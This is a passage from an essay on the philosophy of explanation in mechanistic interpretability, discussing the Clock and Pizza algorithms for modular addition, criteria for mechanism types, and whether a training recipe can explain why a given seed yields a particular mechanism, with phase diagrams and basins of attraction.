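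Even for a single network, the label can depend on what one measures. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 constant-attention networks from one recipe, with the seed determining the initial weights and the choice of training pairs. In the network they examined most closely, the Clock formula fitted the full scores better than the Pizza formula, with an *R*² (the share of variation explained) of 0.98 against 0.86. But Pizza fitted the contribution from the absolute-value part of the ReLU units better, with an *R*² of 0.99 against 0.85.

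This happens because most of the neurons also respond weakly to a wave at twice their main frequency. This second wave raises the right answer's score most when the inputs are nearly opposite, which evens out the scores much as a companion circle does. The network runs Pizza with a correction that makes its output look like Clock's. Zhong's team had isolated single circles before comparing the formulas, which would remove such a correction.

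### The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

McCracken and colleagues propose a description that covers both algorithms. It is based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which can be used to split a calculation with a large modulus into several with smaller ones. For example, 12 is 3 times 4, and 3 and 4 have no common factor, so we can find 8 + 6 modulo 12 from the remainders after dividing by 3 and by 4. The sum, 14, leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, so the answer must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. It also leaves 2 when divided by 4, so the answer must be 2, 6 or 10. The only number on both lists is 2, so that is the answer.

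Each list is a coset, a set of numbers that leave the same remainder. A network can represent cosets with waves. A wave that repeats every three numbers can peak at 2, 5, 8 and 11, and one that repeats every four can peak at 2, 6 and 10. If the network adds the two waves, only 2 gets both peaks.

But 59 is a prime number, so it cannot be split up like this. McCracken and colleagues therefore define an approximate coset, a set of numbers that a wave treats as similar:

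{*c* − *k*₁*d*, …, *c* − *d*, *c*, *c* + *d*, …, *c* + *k*₂*d*}

The step *d* depends on the frequency of the wave. One circle in Zhong's constant-attention network has *k* = 17. Seven steps of 17 make 119, which is 1 more than twice 59, so numbers that differ by 7 are neighbours on this circle. A neuron that responds most strongly to 10 will respond almost as strongly to 3 and 17, and a little less to 55 and 24. The neuron responds to these numbers almost as if they had a common remainder, although they don't.

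A single wave leaves many candidates, so the network combines several. If it uses *m* frequencies *f*₁ to *f*_*m* with modulus *n*, the score for answer *c* is about

*h*(*c*) = Σ_*l* cos(2π*f*_*l*(*c* − *a* − *b*) ÷ *n*)

For the correct answer every wave peaks, and the score is *m*. For wrong answers the waves disagree and partly cancel. McCracken and colleagues derive a condition under which randomly chosen frequencies put the correct answer ahead of every other by more than *δm*, with probability at least *ρ*:

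*m* > (2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2*ρ*)) ÷ (ln(π/*δ*) − 1)

The number of frequencies needed thus grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, or O(log *n*). With *ρ* = 0.5 and *δ* of about 0.156, the condition becomes *m* > ln *n*. The threshold is about 4 for a modulus of 59 and about 8.5 for a modulus of 4,999. They state this as a theorem, but the proof relies on rough approximations, and they call the argument a heuristic in their appendix.

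The experimental results are consistent with the theorem. For moduli from single digits to several thousand, the number of frequencies in Clock, Pizza and simpler networks closely followed a logarithmic curve. The team also replaced the activity of individual neurons with fitted waves, testing ten seeds at each combination of learning rate and weight decay (a setting that keeps weights small). In many combinations, all ten networks remained perfectly accurate. With modulus 66, which is not prime, networks of every architecture tended to learn frequencies that give exact cosets. This last result is the strongest evidence, because it is what one would expect if networks approximate the theorem.

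However, the definition of an approximate coset is very permissive. A wave is positive on about half the numbers on its circle, and McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that any neuron whose response is a wave satisfies their theorem about cosets. The substantial finding is that neurons in so many different networks respond in waves, but Clock and Pizza already had this in common. The team also says that very different Clock and Pizza circuits could carry out the shared template, just as two programs can search a graph in the same order while storing their data differently.

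A later paper by largely the same team, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), goes further and argues that Clock does not occur in practice. The team grouped the first-layer neurons that share a frequency and plotted their joint activity for every pair of inputs. If the attention layer had already added the angles, the points should form a circle. In both of Zhong's published networks, the points filled a disc, as expected under Pizza, and two directions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variance. The team then trained 703 networks of each of four types. The positions of strongest activation were distributed almost identically under constant and learned attention, but quite differently in networks that concatenate the two embeddings instead of adding them.

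They also recalculated Zhong's measures and found that neither always separates the two attention types. Yet their statistics show a strong difference between the groups in gradient symmetricity and a much smaller one in distance irrelevance. They mention that a few neurons under learned attention respond to the sum of the inputs in a way that adding embeddings would not produce. Their results make a pure Clock unlikely in these networks but do not show that learned attention makes no difference.

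### Possible criteria

The simplest rule counts two networks as the same if they give the same answer to every input, but this groups networks by the function they compute rather than by how they compute it. For modular addition with modulus 59, a researcher can check all 3,481 possible input pairs, and Clock and Pizza networks that get every pair right would count as having the same mechanism. Also requiring the same scores would be too strict, because two Clock networks with different circles produce different scores.

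Another possibility is to compare how the networks behave off-distribution. This separates networks that follow the linear rule for forming questions from those that follow the hierarchical rule, although both do well on the training distribution. The comparison is useful to someone who wants to know how a network will behave on new data. But the result depends on which tests one chooses, and two networks can make the same errors for different reasons. The comparison also can't be applied to modular addition, where there are no inputs beyond the 3,481 pairs.

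A researcher can still change the network itself, which allows a stricter rule. Two networks have the same mechanism if they compute the same intermediate quantities and their answers change in the same way when someone alters those quantities. This rule separates the ideal Clock and Pizza algorithms. For 8 + 6, Clock's intermediate result is a point at 60 degrees. Moving it to the opposite side of the circle, at 240 degrees, changes the answer from 2 to 8. Pizza's intermediate result is the midpoint at 210 degrees. Moving it to the opposite side, at 30 degrees, leaves the answer at 2, because doubling 30 still gives 60.

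Intervening on real networks also showed a difference between Zhong's two examples. When only one circle was left, the constant-attention network got no pairs right at certain differences between the inputs, while the learned-attention network's accuracy did not depend on the difference.

This may help explain how the two teams reached such different conclusions. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recorded activity for actual inputs, whereas gradient symmetricity measures what would happen if an embedding moved to a position that no number occupies. Such a move also changes the attention weights when attention is learned, but not when it is constant. Two networks could therefore have similar activity for every actual input and still respond differently to interventions.

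The most lenient of these rules, apart from comparing answers, is to count networks as the same if they follow the same abstract algorithm. Everything then depends on how abstract the description is. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) treats a two-dimensional circular arrangement as a regularity common to many studies of modular addition, including Zhong's, and at this level Clock and Pizza are alike from the start. More detailed descriptions can divide networks that share an algorithm. Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking vs. Learning*, compared networks that learned modular addition steadily with networks that "grokked" it, which means that they memorized the training examples long before they began to get new ones right. In both groups, most neurons specialized in a single frequency. But some of the steadily trained networks remained accurate after the removal of far more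 weights. The groups had the same features and encoded them differently. (What separated them was the scale of the initial weights, which belongs to the recipe, not the seed.)

### Multiple realization

Philosophers face this problem in the debate on multiple realization, the idea that one kind of state or function can have different physical bases. Hilary Putnam used this idea in the 1960s to argue against identifying mental states with brain states. If an octopus can feel pain with a nervous system very unlike ours, pain cannot simply be a particular state of the human brain. One might likewise call Clock and Pizza two realizations of modular addition, or of the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

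William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale objected in 1999 that such arguments often compare things at different levels of detail. If we describe pain broadly enough to include the octopus but describe brains cell by cell, we find one mental state with many physical bases. If we describe both equally broadly, the mismatch may disappear. The same mismatch can arise with networks. "Adds modulo 59" is a very broad description, while a list of weights is so detailed that runs with different seeds are unlikely to match.

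Lawrence Shapiro suggested counting only the differences that affect how a thing does its job. A corkscrew with a lever and one that relies on a straight pull remove corks in different ways, but two corkscrews that differ only in colour do not. By this standard, the frequencies a network uses are more like colour, since renumbering the inputs turns a wave of one frequency modulo 59 into a wave of any other. The difference between adding angles and taking midpoints does matter, because it determines which pairs of numbers the network has trouble with and how it compensates.

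Applying Shapiro's standard still requires deciding what the job is. The differences between Clock and Pizza don't matter to a user who only needs correct sums, but an engineer who wants to remove weights will care about encoding. Carl Craver made a related point in 2009 about natural kinds, the categories that science is supposed to discover rather than invent. He argued that sorting mechanisms into types requires scientists to decide where a mechanism begins and ends and how abstractly to describe it, and that these decisions depend partly on what they want to explain. He was responding to the popular view that things belong to the same kind if the same sort of mechanism produces their shared properties.

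### How the criterion changes the outcome distribution

The share *P*_R(*m*) therefore needs a further label for the criterion *C*, and becomes *P*_{R,C}(*m*).

Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks with the same recipe. To see whether their account held beyond one network, they checked whether each neuron's input and output used the same main frequency, and whether the position of the output wave followed that of the input wave. One could also use these checks to define mechanism types, though the team did not propose this.

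| Criterion for belonging to the type | Networks out of 151 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer for every pair | 151 | 100% |
| Frequencies match in all but at most nine of 512 neurons | 127 | 84% |
| Frequencies match in every neuron | 100 | 66% |
| Frequencies match in every neuron, and wave positions fit closely at every main frequency | 78 | 52% |

A still finer criterion would require the same set of main frequencies. Modulus 59 has 29 distinct frequencies, and most of the networks used three to five of them, which allows more than 146,000 combinations. Hardly any two of the 151 networks would then share a type. For the same recipe and the same networks, the seed therefore seems to make no difference under the first criterion and to determine almost everything under the last.

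When one criterion subdivides the types of another, the share of each broad type is the sum of the shares of the narrow types within it. Suppose 20 per cent of networks compare two numbers by subtracting the first from the second, and 10 per cent by subtracting the second from the first. Someone who ignores the order will report that 30 per cent use subtraction, which agrees with the more detailed report. Shares cannot be converted this way when the criteria cut across each other. If we knew only how many networks pass a test on longer numbers, we could not work out how many use subtraction, because some networks with each mechanism might pass.

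An outcome distribution is thus always relative to a typology, but it is not arbitrary. Once a researcher has stated the criterion, the share of seeds that meet it is a fact about the recipe, and she can be wrong about it. Some criteria are also more useful than others. If she knows that a network uses Pizza, she can make testable predictions about which pairs will get the weakest scores and what will happen if she removes a circle. If she sorted the networks by whether their first weight was positive, she would also get definite shares, but she could infer almost nothing else about the networks from the sorting.

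Many criteria also use a threshold whose exact value can be hard to justify. Zhong and colleagues gave 0.4 as the usual boundary between Pizza and Clock on distance irrelevance, but used 0.6 when they calculated where one algorithm replaces the other. The choice matters little if the outcomes are bimodal and almost no networks fall between the two values, but if many do, the share of networks assigned to each algorithm is misleading without the full distribution of the measure.

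## What is being explained: one network, a distribution or a possibility

Once a researcher has chosen a criterion for mechanism types, she can return to the network from seed 17, which has mechanism B (subtraction) although most seeds lead to A (digit-by-digit comparison). Her colleague's question, "But why B?", can mean three things. Whether "Because of its training" answers any of them depends on the fact to be explained, even though it sounds like a reply to all three.

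### Three facts about one recipe

The single-network question is why *M*(*T*(*R*,17)) = B. Someone with a full record of the run's starting weights, batches and updates could calculate that the network ends up with B, but the record would not show which of these numbers mattered. A complete answer also has to identify the features of the run without which the network would have ended up with A.

The distribution question is why *P*_R(A) = 0.7 and *P*_R(B) = 0.3. Running more seeds would measure these shares more precisely but would not explain them. A complete answer would show which starting weights and data orders lead to each mechanism, why 30 per cent of seeds produce the ones that lead to B, and how changing the recipe would change the shares.

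The possibility question is how *P*_R(B) can be greater than 0. The run with seed 17 already proves that it is. A complete answer describes a route that training could follow in small steps from random weights to a subtraction circuit, whether or not seed 17 took that route. Philosophers call this a how-possibly explanation.

A complete explanation of why a single network has its mechanism also answers the possibility question, because it shows how training can produce that mechanism. But it doesn't show how common the mechanism is. B might appear in 30 runs out of 100 or in one out of a million. Someone could also know why the split is 70 to 30 without knowing which mechanism seed 17 produces. If a recipe gives the same mechanism type for every seed, however, explaining that distribution also explains why each network has that type.

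### The argument against explaining one network by its recipe

The following argument is meant to show that the recipe cannot answer the single-network question:

1. To explain why this network has B rather than A, one has to cite a factor that differs between runs that end in B and runs that end in A.
2. All these runs have the same recipe.
3. So the recipe does not explain why this network has B rather than A.
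4. Only the seed or its effects could explain this, and citing them gives no general insight.

If the argument is sound, the training factors people usually cite to explain a network, such as its data and loss function, can't explain why it differs from other networks trained with the same recipe.

Step 3 follows from 1 and 2, and 2 is true by definition. (The recipe's effect may still differ between runs, since one learning rate may lead to A from some starting weights and to B from others.) Anyone who resists the argument must therefore reject premise 1 or 4, or show that the conclusion is narrower than it looks.

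### Explaining an outcome by the process behind it

Premise 1 conflicts with Carl Hempel's view that a statistical law explains an event only if it makes the event highly probable. Railton (1978), in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation*, objects with the example of a truly random wheel of fortune that has 99 red stops and one black one. On Hempel's view, we can explain why the wheel stopped on red but not why it stopped on black. We also can't explain why it stopped at a particular red stop, although it has to stop at one of them to stop on red.

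Railton's main example is a uranium-238 nucleus that emits an alpha particle. Such nuclei last 6.5 billion years on average, so it is extremely unlikely that a given one will decay in a given short interval. Physics gives the probability as

*P*(decay within time *t*) = 1 − e^(−*λt*)

where *λ* is a constant for this kind of nucleus. To explain the decay, Railton derives this law from quantum mechanics, applies it to the nucleus, concludes that the nucleus had this small probability of decaying, and adds that it did decay. This does not show that the decay had to happen, or that anyone should have expected it. Railton's reply is that neither of these things is true, so there is nothing more to explain.

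Richard Jeffrey had similarly argued that we explain a chance outcome by understanding the process that produced it, so the explanation is the same whatever the outcome. Railton criticizes the exception Jeffrey made for outcomes that are almost certain. Wesley Salmon also accepted that the same circumstances can explain an outcome on one occasion and its opposite on another.

Railton (1981) holds, in *Probability, Explanation, and Information*, that a factor can help explain an outcome even if it makes that outcome less likely. His example is a herbicide that lowers a milkweed plant's probability of surviving the next 24 hours from 0.9999 to 0.05. If a sprayed plant survives, the explanation is that the spray left it with a 0.05 probability of surviving and that, by chance, it did. Similarly, a training setting that makes B rarer could still help explain why a particular network has B.

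David Lewis reached a related conclusion in 1986 from the more general idea that explaining an event means giving information about its causal history. The recipe is part of the causal history of every network it produces. On all these views, describing the recipe and how it leads to both mechanisms would help explain why the network from seed 17 has B.

But this does not refute premise 1, which is about why the network has B *rather than A*. Railton grants in his 1981 paper that his explanations do not show why one outcome occurred rather than another, and he thinks they should not try, because if there were a reason, the process would not be a chance process. Lewis agreed. He held that to ask why one event happened rather than another is to ask how the actual causal history differs from the one the alternative would have had, and with a chance event there may be no such difference.

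In his 1978 paper, Railton restricts his account to processes that are irreducibly random. His example of a process that may not be is glandular fever, in which 99 per cent of patients develop swollen lymph glands. If the other 1 per cent differ from the start in some way that prevents swelling, the 99 per cent figure only summarizes how common the two groups of patients are and explains no individual case. Seeds also fall into two groups, because under a fully specified recipe each seed leads either to A or to B. Seed 17 was a B seed before the run began. It is disputed whether the shares of A and B seeds can still count as chances, but by Railton's standard they can't, so his account gives no reason to stop looking for the difference between the two groups.

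### What "rather than" adds

Peter Lipton made the idea behind premise 1 more precise in 1990. He argued that to explain why *P* happened rather than *Q*, we have to cite a cause of *P* that has no counterpart in the history of the case where *Q* didn't happen. His example was paresis, a disease that develops in a minority of people with untreated syphilis and in no one else. Jones's syphilis explains why he has paresis and Smith, who never had syphilis, does not. But it doesn't explain why Jones has it and Doe, who also had syphilis, does not.

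The recipe is like syphilis in this respect. It can explain why the network from seed 17 has B while a network from a recipe that never leads to B has A. It may also explain why the network from seed 17 has B rather than a stored table of answers, if no seed leads to such a table. But if seed 18 leads to A under the same recipe, the recipe cannot explain why the networks from seeds 17 and 18 differ. The conclusion in step 3 therefore holds for comparisons between runs of one recipe and leaves many other contrasts open.

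Christopher Hitchcock argued in 1999 that the compromise Railton, Salmon and Lewis had accepted was unstable. If we can explain a chance outcome at all, he claimed, we can also explain why it occurred rather than some alternative. Roughly, a factor helps to explain why *E* occurred rather than *F* if it changes the probability of *E*, given that one of the two occurred. Suppose the recipe includes weight decay, and that without it 10 per cent of seeds would lead to B and 90 per cent to A. Weight decay then raises the probability of B from 10 to 30 per cent, so by Hitchcock's standard it helps to explain why the network has B rather than A.

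This is a real challenge to step 3, because weight decay is part of the recipe. But the evidence that weight decay matters comes from comparing two recipes, whereas premise 1 compares runs of the same recipe. A change in probability also does not show that weight decay mattered for this particular network. If the same seed gives the same starting weights and data order with and without weight decay, at least 20 of every 30 networks with B would have had A without weight decay, but up to 10 would still have had B. The researcher can find out which group seed 17 belongs to by rerunning it without weight decay.

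Woodward (2025), in *There is no such thing as a statistical explanation*, argues for a stricter requirement. An explanation has to cite something on which the outcome depends, so that if it had been different in a specified way, the outcome would have been different too. Probabilities don't meet this requirement, because a radium atom with a higher or lower probability of decaying might or might not have decayed. Saying that with another probability the atom *might* not have decayed is too weak to show dependence, since in that sense the decay of an atom in Los Angeles would also "depend" on whether it is sunny in Shanghai.

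Woodward also uses the example of paresis, assuming, as is common, that a quarter of people with untreated syphilis develop it. Syphilis explains why Jones has paresis because he wouldn't have developed it without syphilis, and the 25 per cent figure adds nothing to the explanation. But syphilis doesn't explain why another patient with syphilis did not develop paresis, even though this was the more likely outcome. Woodward concludes, against Salmon, that the same circumstances cannot explain two incompatible outcomes on different occasions.

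Training is a difficult case for this principle. Without training, the network from seed 17 would still have random weights and would not have B, and the network from seed 18 would likewise not have A. By the test of dependence, training with this recipe would then explain B in one case and A in the other, which the principle forbids. One solution is to say that training explains the same fact in both cases, namely that the network can compare numbers at all. This agrees with premise 1 because the seed still explains the difference between the two networks.

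Woodward's view suits the distribution question much better. He thinks the composition of a coin and the way someone tosses it can explain why it has a certain probability of landing heads, but not why it landed heads this time. Similarly, the recipe can explain why *P*_R(B) is 0.3, but not why the researcher counted exactly 70 A networks among her 100. Even if the true share of A networks is 0.7, random seeds give exactly that count only about 9 per cent of the time, and the count depends on which seeds she drew.

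### Whether common outcomes have better explanations

In *Probabilities and Causes* (1985), David Papineau rejects what he calls the standard view, that one event explains another by giving it a high probability, and the higher the probability, the better the explanation. On that view, if the recipe explains individual networks to some extent, it would explain the 70 A networks better than the 30 B networks.

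Michael Strevens defended a moderate version in 2000, on which low probabilities can explain outcomes but high ones explain them better. Woodward discusses this version in detail. Strevens's examples include a gas that spreads through a box after someone removes a partition. According to statistical mechanics, this is overwhelmingly likely, and physicists treated such facts as evidence for the theory. Strevens argued that if the theory explained unlikely outcomes equally well, a gas that stayed where it was would support it just as much, which is absurd.

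Hayley Clatterbuck replied in 2020 with an example from genetics. In the simple model of eye colour she uses, two brown-eyed parents who each carry one copy of the blue-eye gene have a 25 per cent probability of having a blue-eyed child. This low probability is well confirmed, and nobody would prefer a theory that gave a higher but false one. She concluded that a theory with correct probabilities explains likely and unlikely outcomes equally well.

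Woodward thinks both arguments mistakenly assume that observations support a theory only if the theory explains them. Ordinary statistical tests can show that a coin is fair without settling whether its fairness explains any particular toss. The same seems true of seeds, where a count of 70 and 30 is good evidence about the shares whether or not the shares explain anything about seed 17.

Common outcomes may still be easier to explain. If 99 per cent of seeds led to A, "because of the recipe" would seem a good answer to why a particular network has A, perhaps because the details of the run hardly matter when almost any other seed would have given the same result. Woodward makes a similar point about an ice cube melting in warm water. It is informative to learn that almost every arrangement of molecules the ice might have had would lead to melting, but it doesn't help to hear only that such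 ice cubes are very likely to melt. In the same way, a researcher could explain a common mechanism by showing why most starting weights lead to it, but citing its high share would not be enough.

How common a mechanism is also depends on the criterion, as the modular addition networks showed. A good explanation of why a network adds correctly may not explain why it uses its particular frequencies. Railton's 1978 paper has a close parallel. When uranium-238 decays, 77 per cent of the alpha particles have an energy of 4.18 million electronvolts and 23 per cent have 4.13 million. The general decay law can explain why a nucleus decayed, but not why the particle had one energy rather than the other.

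### Populations and their members

Philosophers of biology disagree about whether one can explain the make-up of a population without explaining the traits of its members. In 1984 Elliott Sober imagined a classroom that admits only children who can read at a certain level. The admission rule explains why everyone in the room can read at that level. But it doesn't explain why any particular child can, because she could read before she applied. Her own history, such as her lessons, explains that. Sober thought that natural selection can similarly explain how common a trait is in a population, but not why an individual organism has it.

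The same problem can arise with published networks. If a researcher runs 100 seeds and publishes only the 30 networks with B, her choice explains why all the published networks have B, but not why the network from seed 17 has B. That network would have had B even if she hadn't published it.

Karen Neander replied in 1988 and 1995 that Sober's example leaves out the cumulative effect of selection. When selection makes one version of a trait common, there are more organisms in which the next useful mutation can build on it. Selection therefore affects which traits arise later, not just which survive. In the classroom example, the teacher might choose harder books because every child can already read, and the admission rule would then partly explain why the children read even better a year later. In a 1995 reply, Sober maintained that selection does not explain why individual organisms have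 their traits.

Neander's point also applies to networks when someone selects among them between stages of training. Suppose the researcher keeps only the B networks and trains them further, and they develop a new mechanism that builds on subtraction. Her selection helps explain why the new mechanism arose in that project at all. It is less clear whether her selection explains why the network from seed 17 has the mechanism, because this network already had B and she might have trained it further anyway.

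The admission rule leaves each child's reading as it was, but the training recipe changes every network's weights throughout the run. The recipe is like a curriculum that all the children have followed. If some of them learned to read by sounding out letters and others by memorizing whole words, the curriculum would be part of each child's history but would not explain why two of them differ. Sober's example therefore shows that an explanation of a population need not explain its members, but it doesn't show that the recipe is irrelevant to individual networks.

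### Causes more general than a seed

The first half of premise 4 is true by construction, since any difference between two runs with the same recipe must come from the seed. "Because the seed was 17" is an uninformative explanation because a seed is an arbitrary number. Knowing that seed 17 leads to B doesn't help predict what seed 18 will do.

But the effects of a seed can be much more general than the seed itself, as Woodward's discussion of the blue-eyed child illustrates. Which genes she inherited may be a matter of luck, but "she received the blue-eye gene from both parents" explains her eye colour, and the same explanation applies to other children. Someone who can trace how she inherited the genes no longer needs the 25 per cent probability to explain her eye colour.

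A similar fact about training might be that two groups of starting weights have opposite signs. Suppose this happens with half of all seeds. Of these seeds, 60 per cent lead to B, while seeds without opposite signs never do. The share of B networks is then

*P*_R(B) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.3

If the opposite signs help cause B rather than merely indicate it, they help answer both the single-network and the distribution question. They explain why the network from seed 17 has B while a network without them has A. They also let the researcher split the overall share of B into how often the starting condition occurs and how often it leads to B. However, 20 of every 70 A networks would also have opposite signs. To explain why the network from seed 17 has B while these have A, the researcher would need another fact about the runs, just as Lipton needed more than syphilis to distinguish Jones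 from Doe.

A fact that distinguishes the runs is useful only if researchers can identify it without already knowing the final mechanism and it also holds for new seeds. "Its weights were moving towards subtraction" distinguishes B runs from A runs but nearly repeats the outcome. Whether real training runs offer facts that meet both conditions is an empirical question, so argument alone can't establish the second half of premise 4.

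In *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), an essay for the online magazine The Gradient, the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra describes text classifiers that her co-authors had trained with different seeds. The finished models fell into distinct clusters, and a model's cluster predicted how it would generalize. The team suspected that the runs had become trapped in different basins of the loss surface. But the runs might have differed only in speed, with one cluster made up of models at an earlier stage that would join the better cluster after more training.

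They tested this using checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training. Models near the centre of either cluster became even more strongly connected to their own cluster as training went on, though some other models did move to the better one. This supports the idea that runs can become trapped. Being trapped in a particular basin can explain why many runs generalize differently from others, but to explain a single network, one still has to ask why its run entered that basin.

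### What researchers say they want to explain

Much work in mechanistic interpretability aims to explain none of these three things. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) define the field as a search for explanations that are, among other things, "model-level". Such explanations are about the neural network itself, not the larger software system around it, which may add tools or a method for choosing words. They also want explanations to be faithful to the network. A proposed algorithm is faithful, over a given range of inputs, to the extent that its intermediate values at each layer closely match the network's.

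This is a standard for constitutive explanations of one network. An account of how a network subtracts could meet the standard perfectly for the network trained from seed 17 and fail for the one trained from seed 18, although both give the same answers. The standard also requires no information about training. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want to know why a network generalizes as it does, but they look for the answer in its internal computations. Someone could have that answer and still not know why training produced those computations, or how often training produces them.

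Zhong and colleagues ask more broadly whether networks that rediscover familiar algorithms are the exception or the rule, and they call for researchers to characterize "algorithmic phase spaces, not just single algorithmic solutions". This is close to the distribution question, but where one setting can lead to several algorithms, a map of the phase space would answer that question only if it showed how often each algorithm occurs.

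They also conjecture that the companion circles in their Pizza network formed early in training to compensate for the main circles' weaknesses, and that weight decay later made the companions unimportant. At the end of training, the main circles alone gave 99.7 per cent accuracy and the companions alone only 16.7 per cent. This fits the conjecture, but the final network can't show in what order the circles formed. Without checkpoints from training, the conjecture explains at most how the companion circles could have developed.

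In her essay, Saphra uses "interpretability creationism" for methods that examine only the finished model and ignore how it developed, and she compares their results to just-so stories about how animals got their traits. Some structures in a network may have lost their original function, like the human tailbone, and others may be side effects of training that never had one. Interventions on the finished network can help show whether a structure has a function, but they may put the network in a state that never occurred in training, and its response could then be misleading.

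She proposes only that researchers who analyse a trained model repeat the analysis on several checkpoints and see whether their interpretation still makes sense. She accepts that some simple claims, such as that a unit responds to a certain property, do not require studying the model's training history, and that causal claims require experiments. Her approach has since become more established. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a shift from analysing finished models to studying the training process.

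In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra says that most interpretability researchers ask how a model works, while she asks why it works that way. Her examples include neurons in image classifiers that respond strongly to a single class, such as cats. Networks performed better when researchers prevented these neurons from forming during training, even though the neurons look essential. The experiment shows that image classifiers can do without such neurons, but not why a particular network developed them.

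Her "why" therefore covers several questions that call for different evidence. Checkpoints from one run can show when a structure appeared and whether the network's abilities changed at the same time. To find out why runs differ, or how often a mechanism appears, researchers need many runs. Saphra recommends using the variation between runs as a tool. If a structure and a behaviour are correlated across many random starts, with everything else held constant, this is much stronger evidence of a link than a single finished model can provide. But she adds that companies rarely give researchers access to checkpoints of large models, and even more rarely to more than one training run.

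## Phase diagrams and basins of attraction

Explaining why runs differ, or why a recipe produces a mechanism as often as it does, requires knowing how outcomes depend on the recipe and on the state in which training starts. A phase diagram shows the typical outcome for each setting of the recipe, such as each combination of learning rate and network width. A basin map keeps the recipe constant and shows the outcome for each starting state. A solution's basin of attraction is the set of starting states from which training ends in that kind of solution.

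Both terms come from outside machine learning. A phase diagram of water shows whether water is ice, liquid or vapour at each temperature and pressure. A basin of attraction is like a river's catchment area, where rain ends up in the same river wherever it falls.

### A network with one weight

An imaginary network with a single weight *w* is simple enough for us to calculate both maps. Suppose its loss is

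*L*(*w*) = *w*⁴/4 − *w*²/2 − *hw*

where *h* is a setting of the recipe. If training always moves downhill in very small steps, the weight changes at the rate

d*w*/d*t* = *w* − *w*³ + *h*

The weight stops changing where this rate is zero, which for *h* = 0 is at −1, 0 and 1. The loss has local minima at −1 and 1 and a local maximum at 0, so runs that start above 0 end at 1 (the upper solution) and runs that start below 0 end at −1 (the lower solution).

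With *h* = 0.2, the valleys lie at −0.879 and 1.088, and the ridge moves to −0.209. The ridge is the only boundary between the basins, so every run that starts above it reaches the upper solution and every run that starts below it reaches the lower one.

How many runs end in each valley also depends on where they start. Suppose the program draws the starting weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then 58 per cent of runs start above −0.209 and reach the upper solution. With a standard deviation of 0.2, 85 per cent do. In general, if *B*_R(*m*) is the basin of mechanism type *m* under recipe *R*, and *ρ*_R is the probability density of the starting weights *w*₀, then

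*P*_R(*m*) = ∫_{*B*_R(*m*)} *ρ*_R(*w*₀) d*w*₀

which is simply the probability that a run starts in that basin.

| *h* | Boundary between basins | Upper solution, standard deviation 1 | Upper solution, standard deviation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | −0.101 | 54% | 69% |
| 0.2 | −0.209 | 58% | 85% |
| 0.3 | −0.339 | 63% | 95% |
| 0.38 | −0.523 | 70% | 99.6% |
| 0.4 | none | 100% | 100% |

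Raising *h* moves the boundary, while narrowing the spread of starting weights changes only how many runs start on each side of it. Both changes to the recipe raise the share of runs that reach the upper solution, so someone who knows only the shares can't tell which change was made.

The ridge and the lower valley meet and vanish when *h* reaches 2/(3√3), or about 0.385. Above this value, every run reaches the upper solution. With the wider spread of starting weights, the share of runs that do so jumps from 72 to 100 per cent at that point. With the narrower spread, it rises only from 99.8 per cent, so a researcher counting runs would hardly notice that a basin had vanished.

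Suppose she draws a phase diagram by colouring each value of *h* according to its most common outcome. The colour changes abruptly at *h* = 0, although both valleys are still there and the share passes gradually through 50 per cent. The colour doesn't change at *h* = 0.385. A sharp border on a phase diagram is therefore poor evidence of a sharp change in how training works.

### Phase diagrams of real networks

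Zhong and colleagues drew a phase diagram for the Clock and Pizza algorithms for modular addition. To move gradually between constant and learned attention, they mixed the learned attention weights *M* with a matrix of ones, *J*:

*M*′ = *αM* + (1 − *α*)*J*

They called *α* the attention rate, which is 0 for constant attention and 1 for ordinary attention. They trained one-layer transformers, each with a random attention rate between 0 and 1 and a random width between 32 and 512. Pizza dominated at low attention rates and Clock at high ones, with an almost straight border between them. In wider networks, the switch to Clock happened at a higher attention rate. They suggest that extra width improves the linear layers more than it improves attention, which still produces a single number for each pair of positions.

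They placed the border using logistic regression, which estimates how likely a run at each setting is to pass a chosen threshold on one of their two measures. Because they chose the settings at random, almost no two runs had the same ones. If both kinds of network occur near the border, the diagram can't show whether the same settings produce both under different seeds or whether small differences in the settings are responsible.

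The diagram also leaves out most of the successful runs. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks that reached full accuracy had arranged the numbers on circles, and the team plotted only these. Among networks with two to four layers, the share was 6 to 12 per cent. The others arranged the numbers on lines or more complicated curves, and how they add is largely unknown. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right that Clock doesn't occur in practice, the border marks a change in two measures rather than a switch from one algorithm to another.

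Other phase diagrams sort runs by how training went. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) defines four phases by when a network reaches 90 per cent accuracy on its training examples and on validation examples, which it does not train on.

| Phase | 90% on training examples within 100,000 steps | 90% on validation examples within 100,000 steps | Delay between the two |
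|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | yes | yes | under 1,000 steps |
| Grokking | yes | yes | 1,000 steps or more |
| Memorization | yes | no | – |
| Confusion | no | no | – |

They used a small network that stores an embedding for each number, adds two embeddings, and passes the sum to a decoder that computes the answer. When they varied the decoder's learning rate and weight decay, grokking occurred at settings between those that produced comprehension and those that produced memorization. With a high decoder learning rate, the network memorized the training examples under weak weight decay and failed to learn them under strong weight decay.

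Two networks can learn the same algorithm but belong to different phases because one took longer to find it. With a cutoff of 100,000 steps, a run that generalizes at step 100,001 counts as memorization. *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023) also uses phase names such as "memorization" and "grokking" for both regions of training settings and stages of a single run, so a run in the grokking region goes through a memorization stage.

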